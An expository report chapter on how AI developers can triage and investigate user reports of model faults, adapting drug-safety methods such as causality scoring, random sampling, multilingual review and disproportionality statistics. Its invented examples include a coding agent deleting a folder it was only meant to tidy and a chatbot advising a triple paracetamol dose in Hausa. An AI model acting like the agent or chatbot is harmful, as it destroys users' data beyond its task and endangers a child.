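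The World Health Organization's system uses categories instead of points. An assessor can call the link certain, probable, possible or unlikely. Two more categories cover reports that need more data and reports that can never be assessed because information is missing or contradictory. The Naranjo scale has neither of these, so a low score may mean either that the evidence points away from the drug or that there is hardly any evidence.

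The third method, vigiGrade, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed for VigiBase, measures only how complete a report is. Each report starts at 1, and each missing item multiplies the score by a penalty. The penalty is 0.5 for a missing time to onset (the time between taking the drug and the start of the reaction), 0.7 each for a missing age, sex, outcome or reason for treatment, and 0.9 for a missing dose. A report that lacks both the time to onset and the dose therefore scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, below the 0.8 it must exceed to count as well documented.

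The table below uses the Naranjo questions, adapted to AI, to score two invented reports of the same fault, in which a coding agent deletes a folder it was only meant to tidy. A programmer describes the order of events, attaches the log, says no other program was running, and repeats the task on a copy of the project with the same result. A shopkeeper in Dhaka, whose folder held his accounts, writes only that the AI deleted his files and asks for help.

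| Adapted question | Yes | No | Programmer | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have others reported this behaviour? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Did the loss follow the agent's action? | +2 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Did the problem stop when the user turned the agent off? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it recur when someone repeated the task? | +2 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
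| Did it also happen with a different model? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Was the session so long that this model is known to fail? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did wider permissions make it worse? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has this user seen similar behaviour before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does a log or transcript confirm it? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **8, probable** | **1, possible** |

The scale needs more than new wording. Subtracting a point after one failed attempt to reproduce a fault would be a mistake, because language models don't behave the same way every time and one failure is weak evidence that the fault doesn't exist. If the fault occurs in one attempt in 20, staff would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

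The question about other causes can also disadvantage vulnerable people. The man who came to believe in his mission might have a history of mental illness, which would lower his score by a point. But that illness might be why the model's agreement was dangerous. An assessor should ask whether the model made the harm worse, as well as whether something else could have started it.

Machines can do part of this scoring. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, asked GPT-5.2 to apply the Naranjo scale to 723 American drug reports. The model's final category matched the experts' in 45% of cases. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, and choosing it separately for each case raised the match rate to 72%. But that choice depended on agreement with the experts' answers, so the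 same method can't be used on a report that no expert has assessed.

In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) divided causality assessment among four AI agents, which looked up published evidence, checked drug labels and wrote out their reasoning. The final categories matched the experts' for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-reaction pairs. However, a human assessor turned the agents' reasoning into scores, and apparently the same person had drafted the experts' reference scores. The result therefore shows that agents can help an assessor, but doesn't show that they can replace one.

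### How completeness brings status back in

The programmer's report scored 8 and the shopkeeper's scored 1, although none of the ten questions in the table is about the reporter. The programmer had a log, knew it mattered and could describe it in the language of the form. Scoring the report removed the reporter's name from the decision but kept many of the advantages that come with status.

Drug reports show how much missing information can affect a score. In the reports that Heckmann and colleagues studied, the experts gave zero points for timing in 99% of cases because the treatment dates were missing. Three other questions scored zero in every case. The experts' average total was 2.5 out of 13, so most reports fell into the "possible" category. GPT-5.2 often awarded the two points for timing anyway, because it inferred the order of events from context. This helps incomplete reports, but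 the model can also give points for evidence that nobody supplied.

Patients' Yellow Card reports were longer than professionals', but most lacked important dates. If the missing date was when the reaction began, vigiGrade would halve the report's completeness score. Professionals are more likely to know which details assessors want.

Completeness is still useful, because staff can't investigate a fault they can't identify. But staff should use a low score to decide what to do next with a report, not how far down the queue to put it. The developer can supply much of what is missing from the shopkeeper's report. If the shopkeeper explains the order of events and agrees to share his log, his score rises from 1 to 4. If staff then repeat the task and the agent deletes the folder again, the score rises to 6, which means the agent's role is probable.

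### Safeguards

Staff can make the first decision about a report without seeing the sender's name, employer, follower count or customer tier. They will need some of these details to detect spam, remove duplicates or honour a contract with a business customer, but they can see them after someone has rated the harm. Hiding these details isn't enough, because the writing still reveals a lot about the sender. Presentation alone affected the responses of participants in experiments by Shin and colleagues, and of the systems that Priest tested.

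One possible remedy is to have a model rewrite every report in a standard style before anyone sorts it. When Priest tried this, GPT-4o-mini's gap between levels of education shrank by 94% and its gap between social classes by 87%. But two of Jev's gaps reversed, favouring younger and less educated styles, and individual decisions didn't become more stable. Rewriting can also remove important details, such as signs that a reporter is afraid. A developer that rewrites reports should keep the originals alongside the new versions and test whether rewriting helps with its own sorter.

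Staff should order the queue by severity. A report of suicidal thoughts or the loss of a business's only records would come before a complaint about a rude answer, whoever sent it. Staff would then investigate severe reports that have good evidence, and immediately send questions about those that have little. A shopkeeper who reported lost records with little evidence would get a question that day, while a programmer with a perfect log of a trivial fault could wait. People will learn which words move a report up the queue, and some will exaggerate. Staff can limit the damage by checking the claimed harm at first contact, before they spend hours on the cause.

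Asking the reporter a brief question before closing a report takes staff little effort. Ballard Spahr's *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025) records a similar suggestion from Haendler and Heimer, that regulators could flag "poorly-articulated but potentially valid complaints" for extra review. For a failure like the shopkeeper's, staff could ask what he had told the agent to do, what happened afterwards and whether he still has the conversation. They should ask in the reporter's language, although translation can introduce errors. If the reporter doesn't reply, staff should keep the report on file as unresolved, so that it can still count if others describe the same fault. Closing it as unfounded would penalise people who had lost access to their account or were too ill to reply.

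Developers can test their sorter with the method that Priest used. They would rewrite each of several hundred real reports in different styles, check that the facts are unchanged, and run all the versions through the sorter. They would then measure whether one style reaches the reading queue more often and how often two versions of the same report get different treatment. The test should also include versions in which an important fact has changed, because a sorter that treated every report the same would otherwise look fair. Developers can test human readers the same way, as long as no reader sees two versions of one report.

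### Reserving places for a random draw

Any ranking will miss some faults, including faults that nobody thought to look for. A developer can allow for this by setting aside some reading time for reports chosen at random from each group, such as each language.

Suppose 100 reports in languages other than English arrive in a week, and ten of them describe the same fault. The ranking has put all 100 too low for anyone to read. If staff pick one at random, they have a 10% chance of reading about the fault. If they pick ten, the chance that all ten concern something else is

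(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33,

so the chance of reading at least one report of the fault is about 67%. With 20 reports it rises to 90%.

One report may not be enough for staff to recognise a pattern. If they read ten reports at random, the chance of seeing at least two about the same fault is only 26%, and with 20 it is 64%. A reader who finds one troubling report should therefore search the rest of the group for similar ones. It also helps to keep sampling, because if the fault continues and each week brings a similar set of reports, reading ten at random each week gives a 96% chance of finding at least one report of it within three weeks.

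Staff have to draw reports separately within each group. If the 100 reports were among 5,000 and staff drew ten from the whole pile, they would have only about a 2% chance of reading about the fault. If they drew ten from each of 40 language groups, they would read 400 reports a week, which takes about 13 hours at two minutes each, plus time for translation and follow-up. In a group with fewer than ten reports, staff can read them all.

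Most of the reports in the draw will be of little use, and a team with a backlog of emergencies will be tempted to stop using the draw. But it also tests the ranking. If staff keep finding serious harms among reports that the sorter put at the bottom, they know the sorter is failing and for which group. To make that comparison, the developer has to record each report's group and original place in the queue, while hiding the ranking from the person who reads the report.

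## What happens to reports that are not in English

Randomly sampling reports from each language group helps only if software has identified each report's language correctly and someone can read it. Both conditions can fail for reports in less-resourced languages, which have little digital text for training models.

Suppose a mother in Kano, northern Nigeria, asks a chatbot in Hausa how much paracetamol syrup to give her one-year-old. The chatbot tells her to give a big spoonful, about three times the dose on the bottle, and she reports this in Hausa. To find the fault, the developer has to offer her a form she can read, identify her language, translate her report, classify it, assign it to a reader and reproduce the chatbot's answer.

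### Facebook in Myanmar

The best-documented case of a company receiving complaints in a language that few of its staff could read is Facebook's content moderation in Myanmar. According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014 and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million active users in the country. Users could post in Burmese, but the system for reporting a post was in English. Reviewers in Manila who couldn't read a post said they didn't know the language. When Myanmar's government began reporting posts, it had to translate them into English for the company.

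Machine translation doesn't reliably make up for a lack of reviewers who read the language. A Facebook post from August 2017 called for killing all the "kalars" in Myanmar, using a slur for the Rohingya and other Muslims. Facebook's translation feature translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so this error doesn't prove that a reviewer dismissed the post. But a reviewer who relied on the translation would have seen nothing wrong with the post.

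Translating the reporting form wasn't enough for Facebook in Myanmar. According to an unsigned first-person account on Time.Graphics, the company had a Burmese reporting tool ready by the end of 2014, but it was "a road to nowhere" because Facebook couldn't review the reports. Facebook later admitted that it had been "too slow", and by June 2018 it had more than 60 Myanmar language experts, according to NDTV's *Facebook Says It Was Too Slow to Fight Hate Speech in Myanmar*. By then some 700,000 Rohingya had fled the country. Nobody can say how much of the violence better moderation would have prevented, but Leung's *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance* quotes the judgement that Facebook's trouble with Burmese was "eminently solvable" but "not a priority".

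### The form and the language label

If the form is in English, the mother in Kano may never send a report. OpenAI has shown reporting instructions in English to readers who chose Malay, so this can still happen. The reporting channel may also have the fault that people want to report. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists an AI phone line at Washington state's Department of Licensing that reportedly failed to serve callers in Spanish when they asked. Anyone who rang that line to complain in Spanish would have had the same problem. A developer that uses a chatbot to take reports runs a similar risk.

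Software then has to recognise the language. Hausa has letters such as ɗ and ƙ that many keyboards lack, so people often type d and k instead. If the mother writes ten words, two of them the English names of a drug and an app, the software may label her report as English, and an English sorter may discard it as gibberish. Many people wrote Burmese in fonts that didn't follow the international standard for encoding text, which made their posts hard for Facebook's systems to interpret.

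Automatic language labels are unreliable enough that *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* calibrated its labels against those of native speakers. A developer can ask reporters to confirm the language from a menu, and let them choose two, since many people mix languages. Some reporters will skip the question, so the developer still needs the automatic label.

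### Translation

Machine translation lets a developer read reports in languages for which it could never hire enough staff. Translation takes seconds, so a reader in Dublin can see a complaint about a medicine from a mother in Kano the day she makes it. Without machine translation, her report might wait for months.

Translation errors are most dangerous when the English reads fluently, because the reader has no reason to check the translation. If the software translates "a big spoonful" as "a spoonful", the reader may assume a teaspoon, conclude that the dose was normal and close the report.

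It is unclear how often translation hides a fault in this way, but there is some related evidence. Models sometimes changed a fact even when Priest only asked them to rewrite English complaints in other styles. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models on requests in ten African languages and in English. A model judge scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna almost as high for handling risk in the African languages (96.7 out of 100) as in English (98.8). But Luna's score for language quality was 86.2 in the African languages, compared with 99.0 in English. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 69.0 for language quality in the African languages, compared with 93.3 in English.

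These models therefore seem to understand African languages better than they write them. If so, an English translation of the mother's report is more trustworthy than a follow-up question that a model translates into Hausa. Developers can reduce errors in the follow-up questions by having a Hausa speaker check a few dozen standard ones once, since staff will ask most reporters the same things. To catch errors in the translated reports, they can have two different models translate each severe report, then compare the numbers, units and negatives in the two versions. This will miss some errors, because both models can make the same mistake.

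### Classification and judgement

Azime and colleagues also asked models to sort harmful requests into ten categories of harm. Even the best model scored below 60% on F1, a measure that combines the share of a category's items a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category. Language explains only part of this, since one model adapted for African languages scored 58% in English and 55% in the African languages. Many requests fitted several categories, and the people who set the correct answers had to choose the most obvious one. The mother's report could likewise count as bad medical advice, a factual error or a danger to a child. Developers should let a report have several labels, and shouldn't let one uncertain label decide its place in the queue.

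A sorter may also have to judge whether the chatbot's answer was wrong. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models, including GPT-4o, on the same content in up to 25 languages. The models' verdicts agreed poorly across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This figure probably understates their consistency, because Fu and Liu showed them only correct answers, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. On one task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers, but its kappa was 0.14.

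A newer paper, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026), avoided this problem by using equal numbers of right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. It compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1 with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, and with Jev, the cheap system that Priest also tested.

| Judge | Same verdict as in English | Kappa across all languages | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
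|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 | $0.82 |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 | $0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 | $0.16 |

Jev's verdicts in Albanian matched its English ones 96.8% of the time, but its verdicts in Yoruba matched only 77.5%. Both are less-resourced languages, so a developer can't infer how well a sorter works in one such language from how well it works in another. Jev mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. In less-resourced languages, it accepted about one in six of the wrong answers after rejecting the same answers in English. For GPT-6.1, the figure was about one in 50.

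*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found the same leniency in other model judges, which gave identical content higher scores in less-resourced languages. Standard tests miss this because the judge compares two answers in the same language, and both get the same boost. A lenient judge would decide that the chatbot's dose was fine and the mother was mistaken. More reports wouldn't help much, because the judge would tend to make the same error each time.

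Judging 50,000 reports a week with GPT-6.1, the better judge, would cost about $41 at the price in the table, or about $250 at the price Liu and colleagues paid for a task with longer texts. Either is far less than the wages of 42 readers. But a judge that does well on exam questions may not do well on complaints, and mixed languages may cause extra errors. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found that presenting a comparison in Chinese, or in a mix of Chinese and English, reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of the judges' preferences.

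Researchers rarely check these judges outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers that mentioned model judges, only 33 of which used them in multilingual or less-resourced settings. According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), an average over many languages can also hide a failure in one.

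### Finding a reader

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to disclose how many moderators they have for each language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation* used the 2023 and 2024 figures to compare six platforms. To measure whether X and YouTube allocated moderators fairly, the researchers divided the number of moderators for each language by the amount of content in that language, then compared the result with the ratio for English.

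On average, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic received 55% of English's allocation of moderators on YouTube and 7.5% on X. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English. Spanish and Arabic each had about two per million, 7% of the English rate. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, although people posted 78 times as much in Italian. About 16 million users on X (14% of its EU users), 8 million on LinkedIn (16%) and 7 million on Snapchat (7%) had no moderator for their national language. YouTube, TikTok and Meta's platforms had moderators for nearly all of the EU's official languages.

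This measure shows whether a platform treats languages equally, not whether it has enough moderators in any of them. It also assumes that a million posts in each language contain a similar amount of harm. If an AI developer hires readers in proportion to the reports it receives in each language, languages whose speakers seldom report will get few readers. The number of conversations in each language is a better basis, though it doesn't show how often the model fails in them.

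In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of uneven staffing across languages, using tweets from September 2022 and Twitter's reported moderator numbers. They assumed that software ranked the tweets and moderators read those at the top. Moderators could then have substantially reduced exposure to hate speech in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The software was poor at classifying tweets as hateful, especially in non-European languages, yet half of the hateful tweets ranked in the top 3.2%. Software that classifies poorly can therefore still help if people read the tweets it ranks highest.

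Twitter left about 80% of hateful tweets online for at least five months, and Tonneau and colleagues found no clear difference between languages, even though English had more moderators. A company needs enough moderators, but it also has to act on what they find.

Rules that require agreement can further disadvantage small language groups. X publishes a Community Note, a correction written by users, only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Bassett (2025), in *How X's Community Notes Leave South Asians Disproportionately Exposed to Misinformation*, counted 1,608 notes in South Asian languages among 1.85 million. Only 37 of the 1,608 appeared publicly. Raters found these notes helpful about as often as English ones, but there were too few raters to meet the rule. A developer that requires two readers to agree before anyone investigates a report will have the same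 problem if it employs only one person who reads Bengali.

Public databases are a poor substitute for a developer's own readers. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news coverage, added 109 incidents between February and April 2026. Atherton, who writes its roundups, says much of the work went into finding incidents the database had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world. One was a fake advertisement from 2023 that used the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, which a developer relying on the database would have learned of more than two years late.

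### Reproducing the fault in the original language

A report can pass all these steps and still be dismissed when an engineer tries to reproduce the problem. An engineer receives a good translation of the mother's report, asks the chatbot in English how much paracetamol to give a one-year-old, and gets the right answer. The engineer tries four more times, then closes the report as not reproducible. The engineer followed the usual procedure but tested a different prompt from the one that failed.

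*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) measured how large this difference can be. It put medical questions in English and Hausa to five models that organisations can run on their own computers, and to one leading commercial model. Each answer scored 2 if correct, 1 if partly correct, 0 if wrong and −1 if harmful. The five models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, and 5% of their English answers were harmful, compared with 38% of their Hausa answers. Some of the harmful answers were refusals to help in an emergency. Models also sometimes replied in an unrelated African language.

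Suppose the fault the mother reported occurred at those rates, in 38% of attempts in Hausa and 5% in English. Five attempts would have a 91% chance of reproducing it in Hausa, but only 23% in English. An engineer who made those five attempts only in English would wrongly close about three in four such reports.

The leading commercial model gave no harmful answers in either language, so the risk depends on the model. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on Swiss political questions in the country's four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four on 97.9% of votes, while a model from Mistral did so on 50.0%. *IndicSafe* (2026) found much less consistency across South Asian languages. Replies to the same prompt had the same safety label in every language only 12.8% of the time, though this measure is strict because a single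 different label counts as disagreement. A developer with a very consistent model will make fewer mistakes by testing in English, but it still has to test in a language such as Hausa to know whether the model is consistent there.

To reproduce a fault, staff should start with the reporter's exact words, including spelling mistakes and mixed languages, and use the same model version, settings and earlier messages. They should also avoid adding instructions in English. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared English and Chinese and found that changing the language a model reasoned in shifted its moral judgements about twice as much as changing the language of the question. An engineer who adds "think it through in English" could therefore make the fault disappear.

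Someone who reads the language then has to judge the reply. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their replies were garbled or incomplete. An engineer who can't read the language could mistake such a reply for a sensible refusal. Testing in English as well is still useful. If the fault appears only in Hausa, the engineer knows whom it affects and where to look for the cause.

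### What drug safety does about language

Drug monitors rarely have to reproduce a reaction, but they must combine reports from many countries. The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, or MedDRA, gives each medical term the same numeric code in every translation. A coder in Madrid who chooses *cefalea* and one in London who chooses "headache" enter the same code, so an analyst can count the reports together without translating either.

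The current international format for electronic drug reports, E2B(R3), has separate fields for the reaction in the reporter's own words and for a translation, alongside the code. An assessor who doubts the code can go back to the original. This check is useful because coding loses information and can go wrong even in English, as Medawar and Herxheimer argued about the paroxetine reports.

National centres read most reports before they reach the global database. Their staff usually know the local languages and medicines, and can contact the reporter. In Kano, a nurse might hear a mother's complaint in Hausa and write it down in English, so the mother's original words are lost before any centre sees the report. MedDRA wouldn't prevent this, since it covers mainly European and East Asian languages.

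The system is expensive because it needs trained coders, a staffed centre in each country, and specialists who revise more than 80,000 terms twice a year and translate the changes. Extra layers can also lose reports, as the municipal office in Ho did.

Keeping the original wording is the easiest part for an AI developer to copy, because it costs almost nothing. A short list of numbered fault types, with labels checked by native speakers, would also be cheap. The list would need a code for faults that fit no other type, and frequent revision as models change. A reading centre in every country would be too expensive for most developers, but several could share the cost of paying universities or consumer groups to read reports in languages their own staff can't read. They should pay for this work. Facebook relied heavily on volunteers in Myanmar, one of whom told Reuters that reporting dangerous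 posts "shouldn't be incumbent" on organisations like his.

### Tests a developer can run

A developer can test whether intake works in a language by planting reports whose correct treatment it already knows. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests model judges in a similar way, by damaging a good answer and checking whether the judge prefers the original. To test intake in Hausa, for example, speakers could write 50 reports of serious faults, worded as they would naturally complain, and send them through the ordinary form. The developer would measure recall, the share of these reports that reach a reader marked with the right severity. The test should also include some harmless complaints, since a sorter that marks everything as serious would score 100% on the serious reports alone.

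If 45 of 50 English reports get through but only 35 of 50 Hausa reports do, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 reports in each language, the same percentage gap could easily be due to chance. Staff shouldn't know which reports are planted, and the developer has to remove the planted reports before counting real ones.

Automated moderation can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the content that breaks the rules. The EU requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content but only 0.15% recall, the share of rule-breaking content that is caught. This can happen when very little content breaks the rules, because software that flags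 almost nothing is then nearly always right. Only four of the eight platforms studied gave figures by language, and X covered only seven languages. AI developers could voluntarily publish recall by language, although small test sets would make some of the figures imprecise.

Developers should also measure how long reports in each language wait before a person first reads them, and they should include unread reports in the calculation. If staff read 10 of 100 Hausa reports within a day and never open the rest, the median wait among the reports they read is under a day, even though 90 remain unread. Developers should also record whether the reader used the original or only a translation.

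No one should close a report as not reproducible until staff have tried the original prompt in the original language and someone who reads that language has checked the replies. This will delay some closures by days, especially where the only reader works part-time, so staff can mark these reports as untested until then. The developer can then compare how often it closes reports as not reproducible in each language. If it closes 10% of English reports and 40% of Hausa reports for this reason, a Hausa speaker should retest a sample of the closed Hausa reports.

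## Detecting a fault from counts of reports

Twelve people report in Swahili that a company's new AI model falsely told them a payment had gone through. Staff have translated the reports and filed them together. Whether twelve is worrying depends on how many such reports the company would have received anyway. Drug monitors use disproportionality analysis to answer this kind of question. They first applied it in 1992 and began using it for routine screening later that decade (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025, *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*).

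### The two-by-two table

The method needs only four counts. In this invented example, they come from 100 reports in Swahili.

| | False payment confirmation | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| New model | *a* = 12 | *b* = 38 |
| Older models | *c* = 3 | *d* = 47 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is the odds of the harm among reports on the new model, divided by the odds among reports on the older ones:

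ROR = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc*

Here it is (12 × 47)/(38 × 3), or 4.9. An ROR of 1 would mean that false confirmations are equally prominent in both sets of reports. Small counts vary a lot by chance, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval:

exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*))

In this case the interval runs from 1.3 to 18.8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smallest count, the three reports on older models, so additional reports on those models would narrow the interval more than the same number on the new model.

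The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares shares instead of odds. False confirmations make up 24% of reports on the new model and 6% of those on the older ones, so the PRR is 4.0. To avoid reacting to one or two unusual reports, analysts usually also require at least three reports and a minimum chi-squared, a statistic that grows as the counts move further from what chance would produce.

The two Bayesian measures compare the observed count with the number expected if the harm had nothing to do with the model. The new model accounts for half of the Swahili reports, and 15 of the 100 reports concern false confirmations, so the expected count is 7.5. The information component (IC) is

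IC = log₂((observed + ½)/(expected + ½)).

An IC of 0 means no excess, and an IC of 1 means roughly twice the expected number. The added halves shrink results that rest on very few reports. One report when 0.1 were expected and 100 reports when 10 were expected are both ten times the expected number, but the adjusted ratios are 2.5 and 9.6.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also shrinks ratios based on small counts, but analysts estimate the amount of shrinkage from the data. They fit a distribution to the observed-to-expected ratios of every product-harm pair in the database, then combine it with each pair's count. The ratio for a pair with two reports ends up near the typical ratio, while the ratio for a pair with 500 barely changes.

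In *Real world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system events*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the lung-disease inhaler Spiriva Respimat using these common thresholds, and required a signal to pass all four.

| Measure | Threshold | Swahili example |
|---|---|---|
| ROR | Lower end of 95% interval above 1 | 1.3, passes |
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 and three reports | 4.0, with chi-squared of 6.4 and 12 reports, passes |
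| IC | Lower end of 95% interval above 0 | About −0.3, fails |
| EBGM | Lower 5% limit above 2 | Needs the whole database |

The Swahili reports fail the IC test partly because of how analysts calculate the expected count. When half of all reports concern one product, its observed count can never exceed twice the expected count. This rarely matters in a drug database, where a single drug accounts for a tiny share of millions of reports, but a new AI model can quickly account for most of a developer's reports. The developer can instead calculate the expected count from the older models alone. The expected count is then 6 per cent of 50 reports, or 3, which raises the IC to 1.8. However, this method treats a figure based on three reports as exact.

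All four measures use the same counts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They differ mainly in how they treat small numbers. *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine* describes the ROR and PRR as sensitive but prone to false alarms in small samples, and the Bayesian measures as less prone to false alarms but potentially slower to detect a problem. The delay would mainly affect groups that send few reports. For those groups, a developer could use the ROR to choose which reports to read closely, since a false alarm would waste only some reading time.

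### Choosing the product and the harm

In a drug database, the product is usually a single medicine. For an AI developer, it can be a model version, a feature such as voice or memory, or a change to the software around the model. If one row of counts covers a year of versions, a bug that lasted a week will hardly affect it, but if every small update has its own row, few rows will contain enough reports to reveal a fault.

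The harm is harder to define. AI developers have no equivalent of MedDRA, so they have to rely on clusters of similar reports. Even with MedDRA's standard terms, the definition can determine whether a signal appears. Fusaroli and colleagues tested this in VigiBase, the global drug-safety database, using reports on tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia. They found 3 reports under the term "respiratory tract infection", where they expected 2. When they included related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis, they found 109 reports against an expected 83, which was a signal.

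A definition can also be so broad that it hides a signal. Reports on the drug efalizumab showed no signal for peripheral neuropathies, a broad group of nerve disorders (23 reports, 16 expected). But one type, demyelinating polyneuropathy, had 10 reports when 2 were expected.

The same two mistakes would hide the payment fault. If software split the Swahili reports evenly into three clusters, each would have four reports about the new model and one about the older models. The ROR would be 4.3, with an interval from 0.5 to 40. If the software added 20 unrelated reports about the new model and 20 about the older models to the cluster, the ROR would fall to 2.1, and the interval would again include 1.

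Software that groups reports by wording may put all the Swahili reports together, whatever they describe. Translating reports first helps, but errors in coding them can still vary by language. Fusaroli and colleagues cite Italian reporters who confused "delirium" with "delusion" because of similar spellings. Analysts also have to define a cluster before they test it. If they build it around complaints that arrived just after a release, the test will almost inevitably link the complaints to that release.

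### Why a low reporting rate can cancel out

Multiplying a whole row or column of the table by a constant leaves the ROR unchanged, so a group that rarely reports anything can still reveal a signal.

For the proof, let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the harms that Swahili speakers actually suffered, instead of the ones they reported. Suppose they report a share *g* of ordinary faults in older models. They report any fault *r* times as readily if it involves the new model, perhaps because its report button is easier to find. They report false confirmations *k* times as readily as other faults, perhaps because money is at stake. The developer should then expect to receive these numbers of reports:

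| | False payment confirmation | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| New model | *g* × *r* × *k* × *a* | *g* × *r* × *b* |
| Older models | *g* × *k* × *c* | *g* × *d* |

The ROR is therefore

(*grka* × *gd*)/(*grb* × *gkc*) = *ad*/*bc*.

*g*, *r* and *k* all cancel, so the developer doesn't need to know them. The expected result is the same whether Swahili speakers report one fault in ten or one in two hundred.

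The PRR has only part of this property. If people became ten times as likely to report false confirmations for every model, the Swahili counts would be 120 and 38 for the new model and 30 and 47 for the older ones. The ROR would still be 4.9, but the PRR would fall from 4.0 to 1.9.

A low reporting rate still makes the estimate less precise. If Swahili speakers sent ten times as many reports of every kind, the interval would narrow to between 3.2 and 7.5.

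The proof also fails if something changes how likely people are to report one harm from one model. Suppose a Kenyan newspaper writes about false payment confirmations from the new model, and readers become five times as likely to report them. Only *a* increases, so the calculated ROR is 5 when the true ROR is 1.

Even a correct ROR only compares a harm with other complaints. If the new model halved all other faults and left false confirmations as common as before, the ROR would double. If it made every fault three times as common, the ROR would stay the same. Detecting that increase requires figures on how much people use each model.

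### Analysing each language separately

Now suppose the developer also has 10,000 reports in English, in which false confirmations are equally common for the new and older models.

| | New model: harm, other | Older models: harm, other | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90, 4,910 | 90, 4,910 | 1.0 (0.7–1.3) |
| Swahili | 12, 38 | 3, 47 | 4.9 (1.3–18.8) |
| Both together | 102, 4,948 | 93, 4,957 | 1.1 (0.8–1.5) |

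An analyst who pooled the reports would see nothing unusual. Only 1% of the reports are in Swahili, so nine extra false confirmations would not stand out among the English ones.

Similarly, VigiBase held 297 reports of hepatitis with the antibiotic ceftriaxone, fewer than the 350 that Fusaroli and colleagues expected. But it held 58 reports for patients aged 75 to 86, compared with 34 expected, and 31 for patients over 85, compared with 13 expected. The drug's official information now lists hepatitis.

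Splitting reports into groups can also remove a false signal. The polio vaccine seemed to be linked to growth retardation, with 36 reports when 11 were expected. But small children both receive the vaccine and are the most likely to be diagnosed with the condition. Among children between 28 days and two years old, there were 34 reports when 31 were expected. Similarly, if a company releases an AI model to programmers first, the model will attract more complaints about code, even if it writes better code than its predecessor.

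Once analysts have split the reports, they can examine each group's result (subgroup analysis) or average the results into one adjusted figure (which drug researchers often call stratified analysis). Averaging wouldn't help Swahili speakers in this example, because the standard Mantel–Haenszel average, which gives more weight to groups with more data, is 1.1, the same as the pooled figure.

In 2016, researchers compared pooled, stratified and subgroup analysis in five drug databases, using reactions already known to be real. Subgroup analysis outperformed stratified analysis in all five. In the two large international databases, it also found more of the known reactions than pooled analysis did, and a larger share of its signals were correct. In the smaller databases, it tended to raise the share of correct signals but found fewer of the known reactions. Age and country or region were the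 most promising ways to split the reports.

In American reports from 2015 to 2017, splitting by age raised the number of signals from 58 to 78, and splitting by type of reporter raised it to 64. Splitting by age also found more of the true reactions, but its overall score for separating true reactions from false ones was 0.468, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so someone still had to check the extra signals. Neither comparison tested language. The results for country are encouraging, but most AI developers have fewer years of consistent data than an international drug database has.

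### The price of more groups

If nothing were wrong with the new model, chance would produce a split of 12 to 3 or worse against it about 1.1% of the time. Such a split seems convincing if the developer tests only one language, but a developer that tested the same harm in 40 languages, with similar numbers of reports in each, would have about a 37% chance of seeing at least one. Testing 50 kinds of harm in each language would require 2,000 tests. If each had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the developer would get about 50 false alarms in every round.

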